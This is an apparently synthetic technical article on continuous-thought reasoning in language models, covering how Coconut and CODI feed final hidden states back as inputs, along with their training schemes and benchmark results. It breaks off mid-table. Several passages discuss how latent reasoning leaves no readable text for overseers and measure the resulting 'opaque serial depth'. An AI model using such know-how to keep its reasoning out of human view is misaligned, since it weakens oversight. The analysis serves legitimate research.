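# Feeding a language model's final hidden states back as input embeddings

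## How a language model turns a hidden state into its next input

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, uses that list to score every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, and takes that token as its next input. Continuous-thought methods skip the scoring and picking for some number of steps and feed the hidden state itself back in as the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, the best-known of these methods.

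The idea attracts engineers because a hidden state can hold far more information than a single word. It worries people who supervise AI systems by reading their written reasoning, because a model that works this way leaves no text to read at those steps. Both points depend on details of the ordinary cycle.

### From token to hidden state

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers. These are stacks of layers with the same design (GPT-3 has 96), in which the computation at each position in the text can use information from that position and earlier ones, but not later ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole computation step by step. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and each word is one token. The model predicts the next token from the last position, "is".

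The model first looks up the row for "is" in the input embedding matrix, W_in. This matrix has one row of d learned numbers for each token in the vocabulary, where the width d ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in very large ones. The row for "is" is the same in every sentence, so the vector doesn't yet contain any information about France or capitals.

The fetched vector becomes the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Write r_t(l) for the residual stream at position t after layer l, so that r_t(0) is the input embedding. Then for each layer

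r_t(l) = r_t(l−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

This description of a transformer comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat the residual stream as a communication channel that layers read from and write to. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added.

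Attention is the addition that moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the stream at the current and every earlier position by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value for each position. Each position's score is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the head's width. A softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating them and rescaling them to sum to one. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the current position's stream. In the example, a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and add information about the country to the stream at "is". The feed-forward part of the layer then works on each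 position separately.

By the top of the stack the stream has grown long, because each layer has added another vector to it, and *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) gives this growth as the reason that transformers need normalization. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies each number by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Many recent models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Modern transformers normalize a copy of the stream on the way into each block and apply one last normalization after the final layer. The result is the final-layer hidden state:

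h_t = Norm(r_t(L)),

where L is the number of layers.

### From hidden state to the next token

The output matrix, W_out, also has one row of d numbers per token. Multiplying it by h_t gives one score, or logit, per token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(W_out h_t).

Each logit is the dot product of h_t with that token's row, so a token gets a high logit when its row points in a similar direction to h_t. For the example prompt, the logit for "Paris" should be well above the others. The software that runs the model then chooses either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one sampled according to the probabilities. If it chooses "Paris", the model looks up the row for "Paris" in W_in, places it at the next position, and starts the computation again from the first layer.

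W_in and W_out have the same shape, and in some models they are the same matrix. Press and Wolf, and separately Inan and colleagues, proposed this sharing, called weight tying, for recurrent networks in 2017. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 and Gemma tie their matrices, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 learn them separately. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion up. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 as tied too. Size explains much of the pattern, because tying saves a larger share of the parameters in a small model. The embedding matrices account for over 73% of all parameters in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million, but only about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

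A row of W_in has to give the first layer something useful to compute with, while a row of W_out has to separate its token from all the others when the model compares it with h. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical transformer that has no layers. It can only use the current token to predict the next, so the best it can learn is which token tends to follow which. The embedding of "Barack" should produce a high score for "Obama", but there is no reason for it to produce one for "Barack". They therefore warn against thinking of the output matrix (often called the unembedding) as the inverse of the embedding.

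When W_in and W_out are untied, they end up very different after training. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's rows in the two matrices of an untied OLMo-1B and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports the same near-perpendicular pattern in several untied models. Fitting the best linear map from one matrix to the other raised the similarity in Lopardo and colleagues' comparison to only 0.574. In tied models, the shared matrix ends up more like an output matrix. The one in a tied OLMo-1B resembled the untied model's output matrix (0.719 after a linear map) more than its input matrix (0.525). Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to early training, when the learning signal from the output side is much stronger.

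A tied model uses the rows of one matrix as both input embeddings and output weights. The final hidden state h is in the same space as those rows, but it is a normalized sum of many layers' outputs and need not equal any row.

### What a later position can read from an earlier one

When the model processes "Paris", its attention heads need the keys and values for all earlier positions. The model has already computed these, and they will not change, because earlier positions never attend to later ones. The software therefore stores them in a key-value cache, which *InfoFlow KV* (2026) defines as the set of all past keys and values at every layer. The model fills the cache for the whole prompt in one parallel pass, then adds one entry per layer and head for each token it generates. The software doesn't store old queries, because each one is used only at its own position.

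The cache saves time by using more memory. It adds no information to the residual stream, because its keys and values are fixed functions of that stream. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) demonstrates this by deleting the cache and recomputing it, after which every tested model produced exactly the same tokens under greedy decoding. On Gemma 3 4B, the keys and values take 136 kilobytes per token, while the residual vector from which they can be rebuilt takes 5 kilobytes. In ordinary generation, the tokens determine the residual stream at every position, so they are enough to rebuild the model's entire internal state.

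Much of the case for continuous thoughts rests on a limit to what later positions can read from the cache. Layer l computes its keys and values from r(l−1), the stream before layer l, so layer l at a later position can read only what the earlier position computed below layer l. Suppose a model has twelve layers, and a useful intermediate result first appears in the stream at some position after layer 9. At the next position, layers 10, 11 and 12 can read that result through attention, but layers 1 to 9 cannot. No later position can read what layer 12 adds, because the model has no layer 13.

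Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) pointed out this restriction early, in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, and explained why designers accept it. In training, the model sees whole texts at once. Because each layer depends only on the layer below, the hardware can process all positions of one layer in parallel, which makes transformers efficient to train. Fan and colleagues gave up this parallelism to see how much the restriction limits the model. In their Feedback Transformer, every layer attends to a weighted mixture of all the layers' outputs at earlier positions, including the top ones. They trained it and a standard transformer to follow a walker through 100 random moves and turns on a small grid. The standard model reached 68% accuracy and the feedback model 100%. On short programs that updated three variables, the scores were 33.7% and 99.1%, and doubling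 the standard model's depth from four layers to eight raised its score only to 47.4%. Each time a variable changes, the standard model can find the new value only one layer further up, and eventually it runs out of layers. These were small models trained from scratch. Large pretrained models have more layers, but still a fixed number.

One route from the top of the network to the bottom does exist in a standard transformer, and it is the chosen token. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the two channels side by side. Attention carries information from layer l at one position to layer l+1 at the same or a later position, always upward. The token channel carries it down:

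h_t → probabilities → chosen token → input embedding at position t+1.

This second channel is narrow, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log2(100,000), or about 17 bits. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares roughly 15 bits per token with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each. The larger figure is the memory the vector occupies, which is a poor measure of how much information a model could use. The channel also drops the alternatives to the chosen token. If the model picks "Paris", the next input is the same row of W_in whether "Paris" had a probability of 0.99 or had 0.55 with "Lyon" at 0.40. The first layer receives only the embedding for "Paris", though upper layers can still recover some of the uncertainty from the cache.

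### Written chain-of-thought

The token channel is narrow, but a model can use it repeatedly. When asked for 37 × 24, a model may write that 37 × 20 is 740, that 37 × 4 is 148, and that the sum is 888. This intermediate text is called chain-of-thought. Once the model has written "740", that number enters the first layer as input, so every layer can use it, including those below the layer where it was first computed.

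Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the written steps to working memory and argue that a transformer needs them to carry out a long enough series of dependent steps. To estimate how long a series can fit in a single pass, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted the elementary operations that must follow one another during the pass. For Gemma 3 27B they obtained an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 log2(T), where T is the length of the text in tokens, which comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum length. A longer prompt adds almost nothing to the depth of one pass, but every written token starts another pass that builds on the last.

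The model applies the same layers at each step, as a very deep network with repeated layers would, but *CoTFormer* (2023) points out that each new reasoning token can also attend directly to the earlier ones. To add 740 and 148, for example, the model doesn't have to fit both numbers into its latest token, because the keys and values for both are in the cache. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the reasoning text as the state of a computation, meaning whatever the next step needs in order to continue. This state is always partial, because most of what happens inside each pass never appears in it.

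The strongest models still appear to work this way. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) reports that in open-weight models, the serial depth between one written token and the next tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The paper notes that each pass in current chain-of-thought models ends by choosing a token, a step that is not differentiable. Training therefore cannot send gradients from the input of one pass back through the chosen token to the output of the previous pass.

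### The substitution

For part of the sequence, Coconut skips choosing tokens and looking up their embeddings, but leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A special token after the question marks the start of latent mode. At each following position, the model receives the final-layer hidden state from the previous position instead of an embedding from W_in. Hao and colleagues take each state after the final normalization, which limits its magnitude. Attention works as before, and each latent step adds keys and values to the cache at every layer. A second marker ends latent mode, and the model resumes generating tokens and using their embeddings as inputs.

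In the notation above, the change at each latent step is a single line:

next input = h_t, instead of the row of W_in for the token chosen from softmax(W_out h_t).

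## How Coconut and CODI train a model to read its own final states

A pretrained language model has only received rows of W_in as inputs, so it hasn't been trained to process final-layer hidden states as inputs. Hao and colleagues fine-tune the model to do this. They start with a model that writes out its reasoning, then replace the written steps, a few at a time, with continuous thoughts (final hidden states used as inputs).

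### The input sequence in latent mode

With n continuous thoughts between the two markers, the complete input is

[question, begin marker, z_1, z_2, …, z_n, end marker, text],

where z_1 is the final state at the begin marker and z_(i+1) is the final state at the position of z_i. The model never reuses the final state at the position of z_n, because the end marker's embedding comes next. Later tokens can still read the keys and values from that position through attention.

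Hao and colleagues don't define next-token probabilities at the latent positions, although one can still inspect a thought by multiplying it by the output matrix. They apply the final normalization to each vector and feed it back without further changes. Their main experiments use GPT-2, a tied model, which uses the same matrix for input embeddings and output scores. The first layer therefore receives final states where it would normally receive rows of that matrix.

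### The curriculum

Coconut's training schedule follows an earlier method, iCoT, in which Deng and colleagues gradually deleted written steps without replacing them. Coconut's first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on questions, written steps and answers. At stage k, k×c continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, where c is the number of thoughts per step. Hao and colleagues set c to 2 for arithmetic.

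One of their example problems concerns a man who cuts his grass to 2 inches, lets it grow half an inch a month, cuts it again at 4 inches, and pays $100 each time. The question is how much he pays in a year. With c = 2, the schedule would treat it like this:

| Stage | Continuous thoughts | Text the model still learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | 4−2=2; 2/0.5=4; 12/4=3; 100×3=300; answer 300 |
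| 1 | 2 | 2/0.5=4; 12/4=3; 100×3=300; answer 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12/4=3; 100×3=300; answer 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 100×3=300; answer 300 |
| Final | 6 | answer 300 |

Because some problems need more than three steps, the final stage removes whatever is left of the written solution without adding more thoughts. The initial stage lasts six epochs (passes through the training data) and each later one lasts three, but the model stays in the final stage until epoch 50. For the logic datasets, where no solution has more than six steps, c is 1 and the initial stage is followed by six stages of five epochs each. Hao and colleagues reset the optimizer at every change of stage, discarding the running statistics it uses to scale each weight update.

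### What the loss rewards

At every stage, the model learns by predicting the text that remains. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) gives the loss in a form equivalent to

L = −(1/|T|) Σ log p(x_t | everything before position t),

where the sum runs over T, the set of remaining text tokens. Hao and colleagues mask the question and the thoughts, which means that those positions contribute nothing to the sum.

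This loss does not compare a thought with the step it replaced. At stage 1 of the grass problem, two thoughts replace the step "4−2=2", but training does not test whether either of them encodes the 2. It adjusts the thoughts only to make "2/0.5=4" and the rest of the solution more probable. Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model may find a better representation of a step than the one people write.

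The same freedom lets the model lower the loss without using the thoughts much. Later positions can still attend to the question, so they could do the missing subtraction themselves. The loss would be equally low whether the 2 came from the thoughts or from a fresh calculation. A trainer who wants each thought to encode its step has to add a target for it. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tests this with one extra target per replaced step.

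Gradients reach the thoughts from the text that follows them. If the model gives too low a probability to the 4 in "2/0.5=4", the gradient of that error runs back through the last pass to z_2, through the pass that produced z_2 to z_1, and through the first pass to the question. It also runs back through the keys and values that each latent position left in the cache. In written reasoning, choosing a token would block the first route. Because every pass uses the same weights, each update changes both how the model produces a thought and how it reads one.

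Training this way is slow because it gives up the parallel processing that makes ordinary training efficient. The model must compute each thought before it can compute the next, so a stage with n thoughts takes n + 1 sequential passes. The first n produce the thoughts, and the last processes z_n, the end marker and all the remaining text together. A key-value cache avoids repeating earlier computation, but it doesn't make the passes parallel. Hao and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

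When the trained model answers a new question, it needs a rule for when to stop producing thoughts. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that predicts from each thought whether to end latent mode, and they also tried a fixed number of thoughts. Both worked about equally well, so they chose the fixed number, which means that one-step and eight-step arithmetic problems both get six thoughts.

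### How much serial depth the loop adds

The version of GPT-2 in these experiments has 12 layers. If it answers immediately, information from the question can pass through at most 12 layers before the model predicts the first token of the answer. With six thoughts, the path can be up to 7 × 12 = 84 layers long. The first pass produces z_1 after 12 layers, the second produces z_2 after 24, and the sixth produces z_6 after 72. In the seventh pass, z_6 is an input, and information from it can pass through 12 more layers, moving by attention to the end marker, where the model predicts the next token.

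Replacing the thoughts with six contentless tokens would give the model six more positions to compute in, but the longest path would still be 12 layers, because attention only carries information from lower layers to higher ones.

Written reasoning also lengthens the path. In the arithmetic experiments of Hao and colleagues, the model that reasons in text generates an average of 25 tokens per problem. This takes about 25 passes and up to 300 layers in total, compared with 84 for Coconut, but only a single token links each pass to the next.

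The order reverses for opaque serial depth, a measure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues that counts only computation nobody can read. If the written text is interpretable, GPT-2's longest unreadable stretch is about 12 layers when it reasons in text. Using six continuous thoughts increases that to 84 layers.

These figures are upper limits, and a trained model may use much less of the path. Hao and colleagues found that accuracy on arithmetic rose steadily as they increased c from 0 to 1 to 2. With c = 3, three thoughts per step would mean nine thoughts and a path of up to 120 layers, but accuracy fell slightly and varied more between runs. The cause was probably unstable training, since the loss jumped sharply when the model entered the final stage.

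### Results on arithmetic and logic

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on three kinds of problem. GSM8k contains grade-school word problems, with 385,620 synthetic training examples and 1,319 test problems. The training solutions are bare equations like those in the table above. ProntoQA problems require the model to classify a statement about made-up categories as true or false.

They built the third dataset, ProsQA, to require more planning. A problem lists facts such as "Every terpus is a brimpus" and then asks, for example, whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. On average, the facts form a network of 23 categories and names with 36 links. A chain of links leads from Tom to only one of the two options, and the shortest such chain has 3.8 links on average. Most of the other links lead somewhere irrelevant.

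The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, then answer | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Curriculum without any thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

On GSM8k, Coconut was twice as accurate as answering immediately but almost nine points less accurate than written reasoning. It took 0.09 seconds per problem, while written reasoning took 0.26. Part of its gain over answering immediately came from the curriculum, which raised accuracy by about five points even when nothing replaced the deleted steps. Replacing those steps with continuous thoughts raised accuracy by another 12.5 points.

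The ProsQA result attracted more attention, because Coconut beat written reasoning there by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a kind of search, in which one thought holds several possible next steps at once. But written reasoning was a weak baseline on this task. It scored less than one point above a model that answers immediately, and Hao and colleagues report that it often invented links or followed a chain to the wrong category. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) repeated the comparison and found a similar gap on GPT-2, where Coconut scored 98.0% and written reasoning 74.2%. On Llama-3.2-1B, a stronger model, the gap shrank, with Coconut at 97.6% and written reasoning at 95.2%.

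The last row of the table also gives reason to doubt that the thoughts explain the ProsQA result. A model trained on the same curriculum without thoughts scored 95.5%, and one trained with contentless pause tokens in their place scored 96.6%. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two logic datasets. The thoughts made a large difference on only one of the three datasets, GSM8k.

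Hao and colleagues also tried Coconut on two larger models, with one thought per step and a much shorter training schedule. On GSM8k, Llama 3.2-3B rose from 26.0% when answering directly to 31.7% with Coconut, and Llama 3-8B rose from 42.2% to 43.6%. They suggest that extensive training on language makes it harder for a large model to switch to latent reasoning. The short schedule could also have limited the gains, since other researchers have reported about 30% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B when it answers directly, which is higher than the 3B model's 26.0% here.

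### Training without written steps

Without the curriculum, Coconut starts training in the final stage, where it produces six thoughts after each question and learns only from the answer. It has the same 84-layer path as full Coconut, and gradients reach every thought from the start of training. On GSM8k it did slightly worse than a model that answered immediately, without thoughts. On ProntoQA it scored 52.4%, close to guessing, while the model without thoughts scored 93.8%. The loop made longer reasoning possible, but training on answers alone didn't teach the model to use it.

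A likely reason is that the answer alone gives too little guidance. At stage 1 of the full curriculum, the model has only two new thoughts to learn, and the written text that follows depends closely on the missing step. Without the curriculum, the model has to learn all six thoughts at once from an answer of only a token or two. The first thoughts could become useful only if the model already used them well in producing the later ones, which it doesn't do at the start of training.

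*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers a theoretical account, which assumes an ideal distribution of hidden states that encode the right reasoning but that the model never observes. A model trained without a curriculum must learn from states it generates itself, and the paper argues that these favour shortcuts from the question to the answer. Its theorem is that training on such a biased set of states leaves the model with a suboptimal policy. The theorem assumes the bias, so it explains why a model that has begun to take shortcuts would keep taking them, but it doesn't establish that every model trained without written steps must begin that way.

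*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a model that learned to use latent thoughts without intermediate steps to imitate. The method trains the model to answer easy problems first, then moves to harder ones as the model improves. The test was graph reachability, a task similar to ProsQA in which the model has to follow links through a network. The new method matched the best accuracy of Coconut, 97.6%, although Coconut learned to predict the intermediate points along the way. The new method also learned faster, passing 95% accuracy at epoch 51. Coconut needed 132 epochs when it changed stage according to its accuracy and 468 when it followed a fixed schedule.

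The rising difficulty was essential. In an ablation, accuracy was only 47.8% when all the thoughts were available from the start and the problems were not ordered, and 49.0% when the problems were ordered but there were no thoughts. So a model seems to need tasks it can learn one stage at a time, and written steps are one way to provide them. Graph problems are easy to sort by difficulty by counting their links. Most reasoning tasks have no such count, and written solutions are much easier to find.

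Coconut's results are limited as evidence about latent reasoning in general, because the model had already learned a step-by-step procedure in text and the curriculum then moved that procedure out of the text. Hao and colleagues say that learning to reason in latent space without supervision from language needs further research.

### How CODI trains the loop in one stage

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that Coconut does worse than written reasoning on arithmetic because at each training stage the model forgets some of what it learned earlier. Their method instead trains one model, without stages, to reason in text and in continuous thoughts at the same time, using the text version as a teacher for the latent one. Training a model to imitate another's internal activity or outputs is called distillation. CODI uses self-distillation, because the teacher and student share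 all their weights.

Each training problem goes through the model twice. In the teacher task, the model sees the question, the written steps and the answer, and learns to predict the steps and the answer in the normal way. In the student task, it sees the question and a begin marker, produces six continuous thoughts, and then learns to predict the answer after an end marker. The total loss is

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD,

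where the first two terms are the prediction losses for the two tasks and the third is the distillation loss. Both α and β are 1, while γ is 1 for GPT-2 and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B, where the distillation loss is much smaller.

The distillation loss applies at a single position. Both versions of the text introduce the answer with the words "The answer is:", and the colon is where the model predicts the answer's first token. Shen and colleagues compare the hidden state at that colon in the two tasks, at every layer:

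L_KD = (1/M) Σ_l |sg[h_teacher(l)] − h_student(l)|,

where M is the number of layers and sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the teacher's state as fixed. Only the student's state moves towards the other. Hidden states are much larger in some layers than in others, so they first divide each difference by the standard deviation of the teacher's states in that layer.

Information about the reasoning can reach the colon's hidden state only through attention to earlier positions, which contain the written steps in the teacher task and the thoughts in the student task. Shen and colleagues give a simplified derivation, omitting attention's softmax, in which the written steps add a shift to the hidden state the colon would have without them. To reduce the distillation loss, the thoughts have to produce a similar shift. CODI therefore sets a target for the combined effect of the six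 thoughts but, like Coconut, sets none for any individual thought. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) classes both methods as indirect supervision for this reason.

Shen and colleagues leave the last step out of the teacher's text. In one problem, a man walks 4 miles on Monday and six times as many on Tuesday, and his total through Wednesday is 41. The steps are 4×6=24, 4+24=28 and 41−28=13. If the text included the last equation, the teacher could copy 13 into the answer, and its state at the colon would hold the result but little of the reasoning. Because the text includes only the first two equations, the teacher has to do the final subtraction internally. Keeping the last step in lowered GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k from 43.7% to 31.7%.

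CODI also changes the vector before feeding it back. Where Coconut uses h_t itself, CODI uses

next input = LayerNorm(W_2 GELU(W_1 h_t)),

in which W_1 and W_2 are learned square matrices (with bias terms, omitted here) and GELU is a smooth function that suppresses negative numbers. This small two-layer network is a realignment, meaning a mapping that turns a hidden state into a more suitable input. Shen and colleagues say that its purpose is to separate the latent space from the token space more clearly. The model trains the network along with everything else.

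The loop still runs sequentially in training, and the number of thoughts is fixed in advance. CODI also loses one benefit of Coconut's early stages, in which written text closely follows the first thoughts. Shen and colleagues note that the gradient for the first of six thoughts comes from a prediction at least six steps later, and they expect this problem to grow with longer chains.

### CODI's accuracy beside Coconut's

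Dilgren and Wiegreffe evaluated both methods on the same problems. They trained the models themselves, except for CODI on GPT-2 and GSM8k, where they used the released model. The table gives accuracies in percent, with previously published figures in brackets.

| Method | GSM8k, GPT-2 | GSM8k, Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.8 (16.5) | 30.1 (30.9) | 76.0 (76.7) | 87.8 |
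| Written steps | 41.6 (42.9) | 59.4 (61.6) | 74.2 (77.5) | 95.2 |
| Coconut | 33.1 (34.1) | 35.7 (45.3) | 98.0 (97.0) | 97.6 |
| CODI | 42.2 (43.7) | 56.0 (55.6) | 81.6 | 99.0 |

On GPT-2, CODI matched written reasoning in arithmetic. Shen and colleagues describe it as the first method of its kind to do so at GPT-2's size. They report a 28.2% relative improvement over Coconut, which corresponds to 9.6 percentage points. On Llama-3.2-1B, CODI fell a few points short of written reasoning.

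The pattern was similar on problems from outside the training set. On SVAMP, a collection of arithmetic problems with varied wording, CODI on GPT-2 scored 42.9%, against 41.8% for written reasoning and 36.4% for Coconut. On Llama-3.2-1B, CODI scored 61.1%, written reasoning 66.7% and Coconut 48.8%. In all these comparisons, the written reasoning is a short string of equations from a small model, about 20 tokens long in the training data, so the results don't show how continuous thoughts compare with the long explanations that large reasoning models write.

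Coconut's accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B is uncertain. Shen and colleagues reported 45.3% on GSM8k, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe got only 35.7% when they trained it again. The thoughts and the curriculum together improved on answering immediately by about 14 points according to the first figure, but by fewer than six according to the second. Coconut's thoughts are also known to collapse at larger scale. The comparison with CODI isn't perfectly controlled, because Shen and colleagues trained CODI but not Coconut with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them.

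CODI also loses its advantage on ProsQA with GPT-2, where it scored 81.6% and Coconut scored 98.0%. This fits the evidence that most of Coconut's gain on that dataset came from its curriculum, which CODI lacks, rather than from its thoughts.

The ablations of CODI, all on GPT-2 and GSM8k, again show how much the loop depends on guidance from written reasoning. Shen and colleagues removed the distillation loss but kept the other two, which train the model to reason in text and to answer after six thoughts. Accuracy fell from 43.7% to 24.5%, compared with 19.1% for their model that answers at once. They conclude that the model had learned the two tasks as separate skills. In another test, a separately trained teacher guided the student. Accuracy was 27.1% when the student never learned to write out steps itself and 42.2% when it did.

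The two-layer network made much less difference. Without it, CODI fed its hidden states back directly, as Coconut does, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, to 42.5%. With enough training, GPT-2 could evidently learn to use its raw final states almost as well. Shen and colleagues ran this test only on GPT-2, so it doesn't show how much a larger model, or one with untied embeddings, would gain from the network.

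## The case for treating the final state as a reusable reasoning latent

Coconut and CODI both do better on arithmetic than answering immediately, but we can't tell from accuracy alone what the fed-back vector is. Hao and colleagues describe it as a representation of the model's current reasoning state, which the model can produce at one step and use at the next. Researchers often call such a vector a latent, borrowing the word from models whose training, unlike a language model's, is designed to produce one.

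### What an autoencoder has that a transformer lacks

The standard example of a latent is the code inside an autoencoder. An encoder f compresses an input x, such as an image, into a shorter code z = f(x), and a decoder g tries to rebuild the input from the code alone. Training minimizes the reconstruction error,

L = ‖x − g(f(x))‖².

The decoder gets all its information about x through the code z, so the training objective forces z to hold the information needed to reconstruct x. Many autoencoders also have a prior, a fixed distribution (often a bell curve in each dimension) that training pushes the codes to follow. The prior leaves few gaps between valid codes, so a point close to a valid code usually decodes to something sensible.

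A language model can both compress text into vectors and read those vectors as inputs. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ICAE that does this. A fine-tuned language model compresses the text, and a frozen copy of the same model reproduces it from the vectors. ICAE shortens texts about fourfold.

An ordinary language model has fewer of these parts, and the feedback loop adds some of them:

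| Part | Autoencoder | Ordinary transformer | Transformer with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Maps x to z | Layers map the text so far to h_t | Same |
| Decoder | Rebuilds x from z | Output matrix scores one token from h_t | The whole stack of layers reads h_t |
| Bottleneck | z is the only route | None, because of the cache | Partial, because the cache remains |
| Objective | Reconstruct x | Predict the next token | Predict the text after the thoughts |
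| Prior | Often | None | None |

The lack of a bottleneck in transformers probably matters most. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar et al., 2025) contrasts them with recurrent networks, which have to compress the past into the single state vector they pass from each step to the next. A transformer's memory grows with the text, and attention can fetch any fact from the position where it first appeared, so nothing pushes the model to gather those facts into one vector.

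Coconut's loop improves on this by feeding the final state back into the model and training it to help predict later tokens. But training still includes no reconstruction term and no prior over these states, so it doesn't ensure that the model can use the average of two working states or a slightly shifted version of one.

### Four tests

A fed-back vector can help a model without being a reusable latent. The stronger description requires it to pass four tests:

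- The model can read the vector as an input and compute with it, as it can with a row of W_in.
- The vector is specific to the problem, so that different intermediate results lead to different vectors.
- Later computation uses the vector. Replacing it with one from another problem should change what the model does next.
- The vector is sufficient, meaning that the reasoning can continue from it without any other memory.

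A vector can pass some of these and fail others. One that clearly encodes 740 is readable and specific, but the model might ignore it and recalculate 740 from the question. A vector that is the same for every problem is not specific, but it could still be useful as an extra position to compute in, like a pause token.

Sufficiency has an exact definition, which Teoh and colleagues take from work on decision-making under uncertainty. A vector b_t computed from the text x_1, …, x_t is a belief state if, for every bounded function f of the future text,

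E[f(future) | b_t] = E[f(future) | x_1, …, x_t].

Someone who knows only b_t can predict the rest of the text as well as someone who has read everything so far.

Written tokens fail this test badly. The token "740" doesn't contain the original question or the fact that the model still has to compute 37 × 4. Written reasoning still works because the model can read the rest from its cache. A continuous thought can likewise improve an answer without being sufficient. Sufficiency matters for the claim that the vector *is* the reasoning state, which one could save, move to another context, or study without the rest of the model's memory.

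### Premise 1: the final state holds what the next step needs

By the last layer, the model has done all the computation it will do at that position. If it is about to write "740", its final state h_t has to distinguish 740 from every other number. The state may also contain information about other likely tokens, which is lost when one token is chosen. On this view, h_t already contains the result of the current step, and the model doesn't need to turn it into a word before using it in the next one.

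The objection is that pretraining rewarded h_t only for predicting one token. In the text "Anna has 37 apples and Ben has 24. Together they have 61", the final state at "Together" has to predict "they", which requires neither number. Two words later, the model needs both numbers to predict "61", and attention can fetch them from the cache. If the model passed on only the final state at "Together", the numbers could be lost.

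In an ordinary transformer, only the output matrix uses the final state, because later positions cannot attend to what the last layer adds. Storing 37 and 24 there would therefore have no benefit and could do slight harm. The output matrix has far more rows than columns, so almost any change to h_t changes some of the logits.

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024), which Teoh and colleagues cite, proves that next-token training alone doesn't guarantee a belief state. It also shows that training the model to predict several future tokens at once doesn't fix this. Its model adds an encoder that reads the text backwards and a training objective to predict the previous token as well as the next one. On a path-finding task, removing either addition left the model guessing among the valid paths.

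The repair that Teoh and colleagues propose is simpler. Alongside the transformer, they train a small network to predict the next final state from the current one and the next token:

(h_t, x_(t+1)) → h_(t+1).

They prove that if this network and the next-token predictions are both perfect, h_t must be a belief state. h_t gives the probabilities of the next token. Given that token, the small network produces h_(t+1), which gives the probabilities for the token after it, and so on. So h_t already contains everything needed to generate the rest of the text.

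The theorem assumes perfect predictions, which no real model achieves. It also shows only that the final states contain enough information to predict what follows, not that the transformer can read them as inputs. In this method the small network reads the final states and the transformer's first layer never receives them, so a model could have excellent belief states at its final layer and still be unable to use them as inputs.

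Coconut's training addresses part of the objection. Its loss skips the latent positions, so the final states there can change to suit their new use. The objection is strongest against feeding states back into a model without further training. For a fine-tuned model, its strength depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the states away from their original role of predicting the next token.

### Premise 2: a vector loses less than a token

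The most common argument for continuous thoughts is based on bandwidth. For example, the survey by Zhu and colleagues compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 for a hidden state. A model that turns its state into a token at every step therefore seems to discard nearly all of the state's information.

But the second number measures storage. Kuratov and colleagues measured something closer to what a model can actually read from one input vector. They froze a language model, chose a text, and trained a single vector until the model reproduced the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B could recover up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. Because a language model can guess many tokens without help, they also calculated how many bits the vector saved in predicting the text:

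| Model | Longest book passage, tokens | Bits saved, book passages | Bits saved, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
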